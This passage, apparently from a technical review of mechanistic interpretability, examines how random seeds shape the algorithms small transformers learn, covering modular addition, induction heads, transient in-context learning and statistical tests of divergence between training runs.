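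They then examined the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock model and the Pizza model, the first-layer inputs for one frequency formed a flat disc, the shape that midpoints produce. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in both models. This result is direct evidence against the original interpretation of that Clock model.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared 703 trained models by recording which inputs activated each neuron most. Models with constant attention and models with normal attention differed from each other only about a tenth to a fifth as much as either kind differed from a feed-forward network that receives the two numbers side by side. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separated the two attention types.

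But all the differences between the two types were statistically significant, and the gap in gradient symmetricity was over 60% of the gap between normal-attention models and the side-by-side network. Some neurons in the normal-attention models also had a component that depended directly on $a+b$, as the Clock requires, so their attention did a little multiplication. The new models also used different training settings from the originals, including much weaker weight decay. On balance, the evidence supports a range of mixtures better than two separate kinds of network. Zhong and colleagues had themselves suggested that some models were hybrids.

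### Counting algorithms at different levels

The number of algorithms these networks learn depends on which details a description of them leaves out. The following counts are for networks that add correctly modulo 59 using three circles.

| What the description specifies | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| The answers | 1 |
| That the network combines approximate cosets | 1 |
| How it combines two angles | 2 for Zhong and colleagues, about 1 for Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
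| The three frequencies, ignoring relabelled numbers | 126 |
| The three frequencies | 3,654 |
| The exact weights | practically one per run |

Frequencies $k$ and $59-k$ give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 29 different frequencies and 3,654 ways to choose three of them. Relabelling means multiplying every number by the same factor modulo 59. For example, doubling turns 10 + 3 = 13 into 20 + 6 = 26, which is still correct, but it changes the frequencies a network would use. Relabelling can turn each set of three frequencies into 28 others, so the 3,654 sets fall into 126 families of 29.

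Few researchers would say that a network using frequencies 3, 15 and 17 has a different algorithm from one using 4, 15 and 17, but that follows if an algorithm is strictly a sequence of intermediate quantities. Weak and strong universality are claims about different rows of this table, so both sides of the argument can be right about the same networks.

A description can also be too coarse. Saying that both permutation algorithms "combine information from neighbouring blocks" would hide the difference that explains why one kind of model loses accuracy sooner on long sequences. A useful description is the coarsest one that still predicts the differences a researcher cares about. Modular addition provides little guidance on how coarse that is, because the networks answer every possible pair correctly and there are no harder inputs on which one version might fail first.

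### One network, many explanations

Choosing a level would not settle everything. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that even a single network can have several conflicting explanations at the same level. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and a map that assigns the algorithm's variables to parts of the network.
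2. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests, such as reproducing the network's outputs and responding to interventions as the network does.
3. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.
4. In small trained networks, many conflicting explanations pass these tests perfectly.
5. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only correct one.

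The fourth premise is the empirical one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted, and each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations.

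They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tested each algorithm by changing one of its variables, making the matching change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Two different algorithms passed perfectly, in a combined total of 159 placements within the network.

A single neuron can be interpreted as computing two different functions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts everything above 0.5 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the cutoff at 1.5 will conclude that it computes AND. Both interpretations fit every input, and they can belong to different algorithms for XOR.

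The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms. Under the third premise, two copies of one algorithm in different neurons count as a conflict, but a network with redundant parts may contain both. XOR also has only four clean inputs, so many intermediate quantities fit by coincidence. A task with 120 possible states should rule out more of these coincidences, though nobody has made a comparable count for the permutation models. The most important result for comparing seeds is that two different algorithms passed the same causal test in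 one network.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could stop looking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation help them predict and control the network's behaviour. Or they could adopt stricter tests that require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, and justify anything they leave out. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments.

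### Which comparisons between seeds hold up

Suppose a researcher finds algorithm P in one run and algorithm Q in another. The runs may not differ, because both networks might pass the tests for both algorithms. The researcher therefore needs to test both algorithms on both networks. If P passes in one run and fails in the other, the runs really do differ, even if other explanations fit both. But a failure is strong evidence only if the search covered many ways of mapping P onto the network.

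Different outputs are the safest evidence that two models use different algorithms. Two bracket models that disagree about a string compute different functions, however their internals are described. Modular addition models give the same answers but can still differ in their output scores. Distance irrelevance measures this difference without assuming anything about the network's internals, so it remains useful even if no model is a true Clock. Its cutoff is less reliable, because models at 0.39 and 0.41 would get different labels even though they hardly differ.

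Applying the same intervention to both networks is also a good test, provided the two algorithms predict different results. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza model's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while the Clock model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Patching also separated the permutation models, leaving the parity wrong in one group of models but not in the other. These results would hold even if someone found a better description of either group. Probes alone are weaker evidence, since a network may not use the information a probe can read.

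By this standard, Chughtai and colleagues have stronger evidence for differences between seeds than for a shared algorithm. A researcher can remove the directions for a given representation from two networks, and if the loss rises in only one, the networks depend on different representations. The claim that all the networks multiply matrices is less secure because it would fail if another algorithm, such as one based on cosets, fit the same measurements.

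## Induction heads and in-context learning across seeds

Researchers largely agree on how an induction circuit works, whereas they still dispute which algorithm networks use for modular addition. Induction circuits are therefore better suited to studying what a seed changes when the algorithm stays the same. An induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its input. It is one basis for in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its prompt, as opposed to in-weights learning, in which it uses associations stored in its weights.

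### The two-step circuit

Suppose a model is given the sequence A B C A and has to predict the next token. B followed A the first time, so B is a good prediction. To find B, the model has to identify which earlier token came right after an A, but each position's vector initially contains only its own token and position. The circuit therefore takes two steps, using two attention heads in different layers.

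The first head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the current vector.

| Position | Token | Token copied from the previous position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

The second head is the induction head. At position 4, where the current token is A, it attends to position 2, because the token copied there is also A. It then copies position 2's own token, B, to the output. These steps don't depend on the particular tokens, so the same weights would continue X Y Z X with Y.

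The training seed could affect whether the induction circuit forms, when it forms, which heads make it up, and how many there are, and the evidence differs for each.

### Whether and when the circuit forms

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers on a task that only in-context learning can solve. The models had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give that character's label. The labels were random and changed with every sequence, so memorizing them was useless.

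Accuracy stalled at about 50%, because the model had learned only that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads appeared. Singh and colleagues reproduced their findings with five seeds for the initial weights, and the order of the data made little or no difference. So the seed doesn't seem to affect whether the circuit forms on this task. But this is weak evidence about tasks that a model can also solve from memory, because no other strategy works here.

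The seed can have a larger effect on timing. Singh and colleagues traced the sudden drop in loss to three parts of the circuit: the previous-token step, the matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Each part helps little until the others work. When they supplied everything but the matching, or everything but the copying, the model learned the missing part smoothly and without a long plateau.

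They also built a small mathematical model of this interaction. With a single number for the strength of each part, it becomes

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=(1-abc)\,bc,$$

and the same holds for $b$ and $c$. Each part grows at a rate that depends on the product of the other two. If all three are at 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01, but by the time they reach 0.5 the rate is about 0.22. A run that starts with all three at 0.1 needs about 8 units of time to reach 0.5, while one that starts at 0.2 needs only about 3. Small differences in the initial weights can therefore move the sudden drop a long way.

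*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared heads that attend to the previous token across seeds of four Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. In the larger models, these heads appeared earlier, and their attention to the previous token rose more steeply and peaked higher.

### How many heads take part

Counting a model's induction heads is surprisingly hard. In the main run that Singh and colleagues analyzed, all eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, but those seven together also reached about 98% with the strongest switched off. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would have seen almost no effect from seven of the eight and might have concluded that the model had a single induction head.

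The previous-token step was redundant too. Three heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, and together they fed the three strongest induction heads along six working paths. The number of heads counted therefore depends on the researcher's cutoff, and models trained from two seeds could get different counts without working very differently.

Initial weights influence which head becomes the strongest. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same initial weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on in each run. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full set, and the fastest was the one that had become strongest in the full model. Since the heads have the same design, the difference must come from their initial weights. The rest of the order was less predictable. The second-strongest head in the full model was the third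 slowest on its own, perhaps because it had benefited from the strongest head's presence.

With another seed, a different head might well come first, but that alone would be only a difference in numbering.

Parts of two models may still not be interchangeable. Singh and colleagues froze trained first layers from three seeds, all with working previous-token heads, and trained a new second layer on top of each. The second layer learned much faster when its initial weights came from the same seed as the first layer. Every first layer supplied the previous-token information, but each wrote it in different directions of the residual stream. Much of this difference is the rotational freedom described earlier.

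In the same experiments, some models solved the task differently when there were only two labels in total. They had a head that attended to the wrong label, and they copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one. With more than two labels, this "anti-induction" method appeared only when the researchers forced a head to attend to the wrong label. So even a task designed for induction doesn't guarantee which algorithm a model learns.

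Two induction heads in one model can also have partly different jobs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, studied this in a two-layer language model without feed-forward blocks. Their measure builds on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how tightly a trained solution constrains the weights around it. To estimate it, a researcher samples weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$ and calculates how much the loss rises on average:

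$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favors low-loss weights. A low coefficient means the weights can change a lot with little increase in loss. The refined version varies the weights of just one head, and it can measure the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the whole training distribution.

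Wang and colleagues tracked this value for every head throughout training. Heads that ended up with the same function had similarly shaped curves. In the second layer, the value was low for heads that followed a simple procedure, such as induction, and high for heads that had memorized many common word sequences.

At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that it specializes partly in code. The two heads also began contributing to in-context learning at different times.

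This division of labor differs from the redundancy in the character task, where the heads mostly added to one another's effect. If one seed produces a single induction head and another produces two, a researcher can't tell from the count alone whether the second model's heads are redundant or do different work. The researcher would have to remove each head separately, then both together, and compare how much performance drops on different kinds of text.

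### Which layers hold the circuit

An induction circuit can use heads in any two layers, provided the previous-token head is in the earlier one. A model with three layers and one head per layer therefore has three possible pairs of layers. Circuits that use different pairs are really different, because renumbering can't move a head from one layer to another.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) examined how the choice among them depends on the initial weights in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, training on tasks like this one can be described with a few directions in weight space. Each direction corresponds to a simple action, such as attending to the previous position. If a model's weights start as a combination of these directions, they remain one throughout training, so a researcher can track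 a few numbers instead of every weight.

They then varied two of the starting values and recorded which circuit the model learned. The first, $\beta$, is how strongly the layer 2 head matches tokens using what the layer 1 head has copied. The second, $\beta''$, is the strength of the same kind of link from layer 2 to layer 3.

| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting values that favored this circuit |
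|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | layer 2 | large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ |
| layer 1 | layer 3 | larger $\beta$ |
| layer 2 | layer 3 | large $\beta''$ |

A circuit's success depends on more than the initial strength of its own links. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a strong $\beta$, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs a large $\beta''$, though neither circuit uses the link that helps it. Only in the last row is the helpful link, $\beta''$, part of the circuit that wins, the one in layers 2 and 3.

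Musat and colleagues explain this through cooperation and competition. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share the same previous-token head, so progress on one helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it uses the same layers for different things. A large $\beta''$ strengthens this third circuit, which holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3. That may let the circuit in layers 1 and 2 dominate.

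The boundaries between outcomes fit this account. The outcome switched sharply between the competing circuits as the starting values changed, but more gradually between the two cooperating circuits. Near a sharp boundary, a slight difference in initial weights is enough to place the circuit in different layers.

An ordinary seed sets $\beta$ and $\beta''$ along with every other weight, so this experiment shows how a seed could select a circuit but not how often seeds would produce each one. The experiment also used one head per layer, and a model with more heads could form several of these circuits at once, as the eight-head models did on the character task. The explanation of why $\beta''$ helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2 is plausible given the outcomes, but the researchers did not isolate the effect by blocking the third circuit.

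### Matching attention heads across language models

The language models that Bali and colleagues compared offer a broader view, because they scored every attention head and not only induction heads. They trained 26 model configurations, with only 5 seeds for each 12-layer one. Written out, their similarity score for head $i$ in model $m$ is

$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\left(A_i^m(p),\,A_j^n(p)\right).$$

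$A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector. $P$ is the set of prompts, $N$ is the number of models, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of sibling model $n$. The cosine is 1 when two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions.

In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between about 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models. Stability scores also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Models trained with AdamW, an optimizer with a form of weight decay, had more stable heads than those trained with Adam, especially when the models were deep. Both groups made about equally good predictions, so performance did not indicate how closely the heads of two models trained from different seeds would match.

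The scores need careful interpretation because several heads in one model can all match the same head in another. A model with two induction heads and a model with one could therefore look equally stable. Heads within the first and last layers also resembled one another more than heads within the middle layers did. This may explain some of the high scores in those layers, since almost any head will be a good match when the heads in a layer are nearly alike. Attention patterns also show where a head reads from but not what it copies.

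Bali and colleagues also compared each head's stability with the damage caused by removing it. They concluded that unstable heads matter more in later layers, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that middle-layer heads vary.

The formula compares heads only within a layer, so a head that does the same job one layer later in a sibling model would also get a low score. When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, scores rose slightly, but the dip in the middle layers remained. Most heads' best matches were still at about the same depth. Middle-layer heads were more likely to have their best match in a neighboring layer, so part of their instability is a difference in which layer they occupy.

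Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found such a change for one behavior. They studied how Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, uses context to interpret ambiguous words such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head attended from the noun to the word before it that settled its meaning, at 154 checkpoints for each of the model's nine released seeds.

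In all nine seeds, the attention of the most relevant head changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, out of 143,000. The models' ability to separate the two meanings also changed sharply at similar checkpoints, although their final scores varied. The head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

Across these seeds, the behavior develops at about the same time but in different parts of the network. One might guess the opposite from the toy model of induction, in which timing is sensitive to the starting point. But the checkpoints were up to a thousand steps apart at this stage, so smaller differences in timing could have gone unnoticed.

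These heads may also be simpler than their role suggests. In the test sentences, the informative word always came right before the noun. When Rivière and Trott put "kind of" or a similar phrase between the two words, the most attentive head in their main model attended mostly to "of" instead, as a previous-token head would. A second head in the same layer still attended to the informative word. Removing both heads made the main model worse at separating meanings, so they do contribute, but Rivière and Trott did not repeat the removal in the nine seeds. The split between layers 3 and 4 is therefore firm evidence of where the attention develops, but weaker evidence of which heads each seed depends on.

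### In-context learning that appears and then fades

The comparisons so far cover only models at the end of training, but a model can learn to answer from context and then stop doing so as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using a task that a model can solve in two ways.

As in the induction task, the model was given labelled characters and had to label one more. The default version had 1,600 classes of character, with 20 images of each. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by the one to label, and three of the eight were from the same class as that last image. Here, though, every class kept the same label throughout training. The model could copy the label of a matching character in the context, or it could ignore the context and recall the label from its weights. Both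 strategies gave the right answer on every training sequence.

Two tests separated in-context learning from the use of stored associations. In the first, the context showed two classes labeled 0 and 1, with the labels assigned at random for each sequence, so a model had to use the context to score above 50%. In the second, the context contained no example of the class being tested, so only stored associations could help.

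In-context learning appeared first. Then accuracy on the first test peaked and declined, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that an ability was disappearing. An earlier experiment with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and so did not show the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

The loss can keep falling even when every training answer is correct. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss for an example from about 0.01 to 0.001. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying from context is at a disadvantage here because attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions, so the copied answer is never quite certain. A stored association may get closer to certainty. They did not test this explanation.

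Several changes to the data or the model altered how long in-context learning lasted.

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More classes | higher peak and slower decline |
| More images per class | higher peak up to a point, but faster decline |
| Some classes moderately more common than others | much later peak and slow decline |
| A few classes extremely common | never appears |
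| Wider model | higher peak and slower decline |
| Deeper model | no consistent effect |
| Moderate L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights | no decline within the training time tested |

The effect of width suggests that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. To test this, the researchers trained models on data that allowed only one strategy. Extra width consistently helped models learn from stored associations but did not consistently help them learn from context. In-context learning therefore probably lasts longer in wide models because the competition is weaker, not because wide models are better at using context.

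### Competition with a shared second layer

Competition explains why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced its rise and fall in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyze in detail. In that model, a hybrid strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning replaces in-context learning. The model recalls the character's label from its weights, finds that label in the context, and copies it.

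Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and Y always has 25. The following sequences distinguish the two strategies.

| Labelled characters in the context | Question | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 | X | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 |
| V 24, W 31 | X | guesses | 24 |
| V 18, W 31 | X | guesses | guesses |

In the second row, the context contradicts the training labels, so the model's answer shows which strategy dominates. The last row shows that the hybrid isn't pure recall, because it needs the label to be present in the context. By the end of a very long run, the model was nearly perfect on sequences like the third row. On sequences like the fourth, it gave the right label only about 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among all 12,800 labels.

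The two strategies use almost the same second layer, whose heads copy a label from the context to the output. The first layer determines which label they copy. While its heads attend to the previous token, each label's vector also holds the character before it, and the model matches the question to that character. Later, the first-layer heads attend mostly to their own position. The researchers believe each label's vector then represents the kind of character that usually has that label in training, so the second layer matches the question to that instead.

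Swapping layers between checkpoints supported this account. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of checkpoints after the initial plateau with the second layer of the final model, the models behaved almost as before. When they held the first layer fixed at some point in training, the strategy stopped changing. The switch between strategies therefore happens mainly in the first layer.

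The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, with the same large number of characters, the model plateaued and learned very slowly. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a model that had ended up using the hybrid strategy. So as the hybrid slowly develops, it builds a component that in-context learning needs. The researchers call this "coopetition" because the two strategies cooperate through the second layer and compete for the first.

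This help is available only for a limited period. The researchers trained another model on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve and took its second layer at different times. In-context learning could develop with a second layer taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not with an earlier or later one. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching to the ordinary data did not bring in-context learning back.

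They summarized these interactions in a loss function:

$$L=\left(\lVert a^*b^*c^*-abc\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*b^*c^*-dbc\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2.$$

Each letter stands for a vector, each product is a tensor product, and stars mark the target values. In-context learning and the hybrid both need $b$ and $c$, but in-context learning also needs $a$, while the hybrid needs $d$. Because of the constant $\mu$, in-context learning alone can never bring the loss to zero. The last term penalizes having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, which represents competition for the first layer. Because $d$ is a longer vector, it takes longer to learn. In simulations, $a$ therefore grew first and later shrank back towards zero as $d$ replaced it.

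With $\mu=0$, the faster strategy stayed. This suggested that in-context learning would last if it could do the task as well as the hybrid. In the original data, the context and the question usually contained different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

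In-context learning doesn't always come first. In the two-layer models of Musat and colleagues, which learned pairs of associated tokens, in-weights learning emerged earlier and slowed the induction circuit down. They derived the size of this effect. If a fraction $f_r$ of the questions involve rare tokens with no stored partner, and common tokens have an unusual partner a fraction $f_v$ of the time, then a fully developed in-weights circuit multiplies the training signal for the induction circuit by about

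$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v.$$

When both fractions are 0.1, this is 0.19, so the induction circuit receives about a fifth of the signal it otherwise would. Models learned stored associations quickly in that task, but in the character task, which has thousands of classes, they learned them slowly enough that in-context learning appeared first.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the order without looking at circuits. They model training as a learner weighing two strategies, one that memorizes the tasks seen in training and one that works for the whole family of tasks they came from. The learner judges each strategy by how well it predicts the data and how complex it is. Memorizing predicts the training data better but is more complex, so the general strategy is favored early on. The advantage in prediction grows with every example, while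 the penalty for complexity stays fixed. In the simplest version, if memorizing lowers loss by 0.01 units per example and its complexity penalty is 1,000 units larger, it becomes the better choice after 100,000 examples.

This account closely predicted transformers' outputs throughout training and correctly implied that a greater variety of tasks would delay the change to memorization. It complements the circuit-level explanation, which shows how a transformer gets from one strategy to the other. Because it is based on the data and the amount of training, not a particular model's initial weights, it describes how a run typically goes but doesn't explain why one seed would change strategy earlier than another.

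### Comparing seeds at a fixed step

Transience is a change within one run, and in experiments on it the overall course of training differed little between seeds. The 2023 study ran each experiment with two seeds, and the results did not differ qualitatively. In the 2025 replication, Singh and colleagues tried a few seeds for the initial weights and for the data. The data seed made little or no difference. The initial weights could change the exact timing of the rise and fall, but the curves kept the same general shape.

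In their simulations of the loss function, the timing and size of the changes also varied across 12 seeds. The order stayed much the same, except that some seeds were still on the initial plateau when the simulation ended.

A difference in timing can still look like a difference in mechanism. The main two-layer run used both strategies between roughly 3 and 20 million training sequences, as it gradually shifted from one to the other. Suppose the hybrid becomes dominant after 8 million sequences in run 1 and after 12 million in run 2. A researcher gives both models the context "X 25, Y 24" and asks for the label of X, which was 24 in training.

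| Training sequences seen | Run 1 answers | Run 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 25 | 25 |
| 10 million | 24 | 25 |
| 20 million | 24 | 24 |

If the researcher stops both runs at 10 million sequences, the two models give different answers to this question, even though both label ordinary training sequences correctly. In the first layer, most of the attention is on the current position in run 1 and on the previous position in run 2. The models rely on different mechanisms at that step, but it would be wrong to conclude that the seeds lead to different solutions, because run 2 goes through the same change 4 million sequences after run 1.

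Testing several checkpoints from each run would reveal the delay. The researcher could then compare the runs at the same stage of learning instead of the same training step, for instance when each first answers half of the contradictory sequences from context. The evidence for a lasting difference is stronger for the bracket models that settled on different rules, because their answers on unfamiliar strings continued to differ for nearly all of the remaining training.

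Even a long training run may not show which strategy a model will finally settle on. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward blocks to their two-layer model and used fewer images per class, in-context learning appeared, faded, and then came back. They could not say which strategy such models would end up with. A researcher who stopped training after in-context learning faded but before it came back would have recorded it as lost.

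## How often runs diverge

How often runs diverge depends on the architecture, the dataset and the training settings. It also depends on when training stops, because one run may simply lag behind another.

### Defining the rate

Fix all four of these, and let $M(s)$ be the mechanism that a run with seed $s$ ends up with. The rate of mechanism $m$ is the probability that a new seed yields it:

$$p_m=\Pr_s\left[M(s)=m\right].$$

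Two new seeds then yield different mechanisms with probability

$$d=1-\sum_m p_m^2.$$

Gatmiry and colleagues came close to measuring these quantities directly. In one setting of their sorting experiment, which varied only the initial weights, 26 of 100 models needed the second attention layer. If that share is the true rate, two new models would differ in this respect about 38% of the time.

The 26% figure comes from runs with one order of the training data, and another order might give a different percentage. The length of training seems to matter less here. In a related set of 775 models, training for 100,000 steps instead of 60,000 did not change any model from one type to the other, although 16 models stopped solving the task.

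*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports the fraction of seeds that learn the true rule in each fixed configuration, with 30 seeds for its main tasks. It counts a run as successful if the model gets all 2,048 test examples right at any check during training, even if it later loses the rule. For models whose answers kept changing, like the question models of Qin and colleagues, this fraction could be far higher than the share that follow the rule at the end of training.

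A share pooled over several settings does not estimate the rate in any one of them. When Gatmiry and colleagues raised the scale of the second layer's initial weights from 0.010 to 0.013, the share of models that needed both layers rose from 26% to 100%. When they raised the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead, the share fell to 0%. Pooling 100 models from each of these three settings would give 42%, which is not the rate in any of them, and that figure would change if the settings had unequal numbers of models. The 24.4% share of bracket transformers that followed Equal-Count exactly has the same problem, since nearly all the models that did so had one layer.

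### Ambiguous tasks and ordinary data

Researchers studying divergence look for settings where it happens. For the task of finding the smallest number in a list, Gatmiry and colleagues tried a range of initial weight scales and picked one at which both types of model were about equally common, so the even split results from their choice. Li and colleagues removed every bracket string that could have distinguished between their two rules. Such experiments show what seeds do when the data allow more than one solution, but not how often that happens with ordinary data.

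The choice of seed can make little difference when a model trained on an ordinary dataset is tested on similar inputs. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average run on the other half by only 0.02 points, so most of their advantage was luck with particular images.

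Mistakes on different images were also nearly independent. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs got the first right and 60.7% got the second right. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the runs would have gotten both right, and 21.83% did. If groups of runs had learned different rules for whole kinds of familiar image, more of their mistakes would have occurred together, as they did for BERT on HANS.

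Jordan found exceptions in two cases, when training is unstable and when the test data differ from the training data. Differences between learned rules tend to show up in the second case.

### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured how results across many seeds change with model size. They trained transformers from random weights on two tasks and tested them on examples longer than any in the training data.

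| | Counting | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Task | given 5 and 9, write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | add two numbers, writing the last digit first |
| Longest training example | 30 | 35 |
| Test length | 60 | 40 |
| Seeds per model size | 250 | 200 |

In the addition task, the input also included hints marking which digits belonged together. The score was the share of answers with every symbol correct.

The smallest addition models all failed at length 40. As model size increased, a separate group of high-scoring runs appeared abruptly, rather than all runs improving together. This group appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width. (Their appendix also lists two-layer models among the most clearly divided, so the depth threshold may be lower.) Above these thresholds, the chance that a run would succeed mostly rose with model size.

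This pattern can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. The most common result switches from failure to success, although the probability of success has risen by only 20 percentage points. A researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden jump, a steady improvement or a drop, depending on the seeds. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds that produced a jump and others that produced steady improvement on the same task.

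Larger models do not always succeed more often. Among four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The average among runs that scored above 50% kept improving, so overall accuracy fell because fewer runs succeeded. All one-layer counting models were nearly perfect at length 30, but none succeeded at length 60, whatever their width. With two layers and eight heads per layer, about 25% of runs failed.

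### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

Counting an answer as correct only when every symbol is correct could by itself create a split between runs. If a model gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{40}$. That is 1.5% when $q=0.90$ and 67% when $q=0.99$, so two runs that differ modestly in accuracy on single digits can seem qualitatively different.

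Zhao and colleagues checked this with a score that has no cutoff. For each answer $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the loss on the worst symbol, then averaged over answers:

$$E=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x),$$

where $L_i(x)$ is the loss on symbol $i$. The addition models still formed two clusters at sizes where their accuracy had been divided. In the counting task, the failing runs were more spread out, but the most clearly divided setting still had a visible second hump.

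They then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Because pretraining a language model hundreds of times would have been too expensive, they took a pretrained model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained the whole model on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. They repeated this with 80 random replacements for each mixture.

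The smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, mostly scored near 0% when 5% of the training data were exam questions. At 10%, its runs divided into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, every run scored about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so at 10%, but its runs also divided into clusters when there were fewer exam questions.

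To test whether such clusters could be accidental, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test. Let $F(x)$ be the share of runs that score $x$ or less. The test finds the single-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve $G$ stays closest to $F$, and measures the largest remaining gap:

$$D=\min_{G}\ \max_x\ |F(x)-G(x)|.$$

Suppose half the runs score 0 and half score 100. $F$ stays at 0.5 between the two scores and jumps to 1 at 100. A single-peaked distribution with its peak at 0 can't also jump at 100, so the best $G$ passes through 0.75 there, which is 0.25 above $F$ just before the jump and 0.25 below it just after. The dip is therefore 0.25, the largest possible. A perfectly even spread of many runs has a dip close to 0.

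The p-value is the chance of getting a dip at least as large from the same number of runs if the true distribution has one peak. For the smaller Qwen model trained with 10% exam questions, it was below 0.001, even when runs were scored by loss instead of accuracy. The loss on the general training data, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, which suggests that the split is specific to the exam.

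The dip test is less sensitive to rare outcomes. If 90% of runs score 0 and 10% score 100, the dip is only 0.05, which a small sample can produce by chance. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that every seed leads to the same outcome.

### Clusters of scores and kinds of algorithm

Two clusters of scores do not establish that the runs learned two algorithms. In the Qwen experiment, some models scored near 0%, much worse than guessing, because they failed to answer in the required format. The clusters separate models that learned the format from models that didn't, and the two groups could have similar knowledge of the subject.

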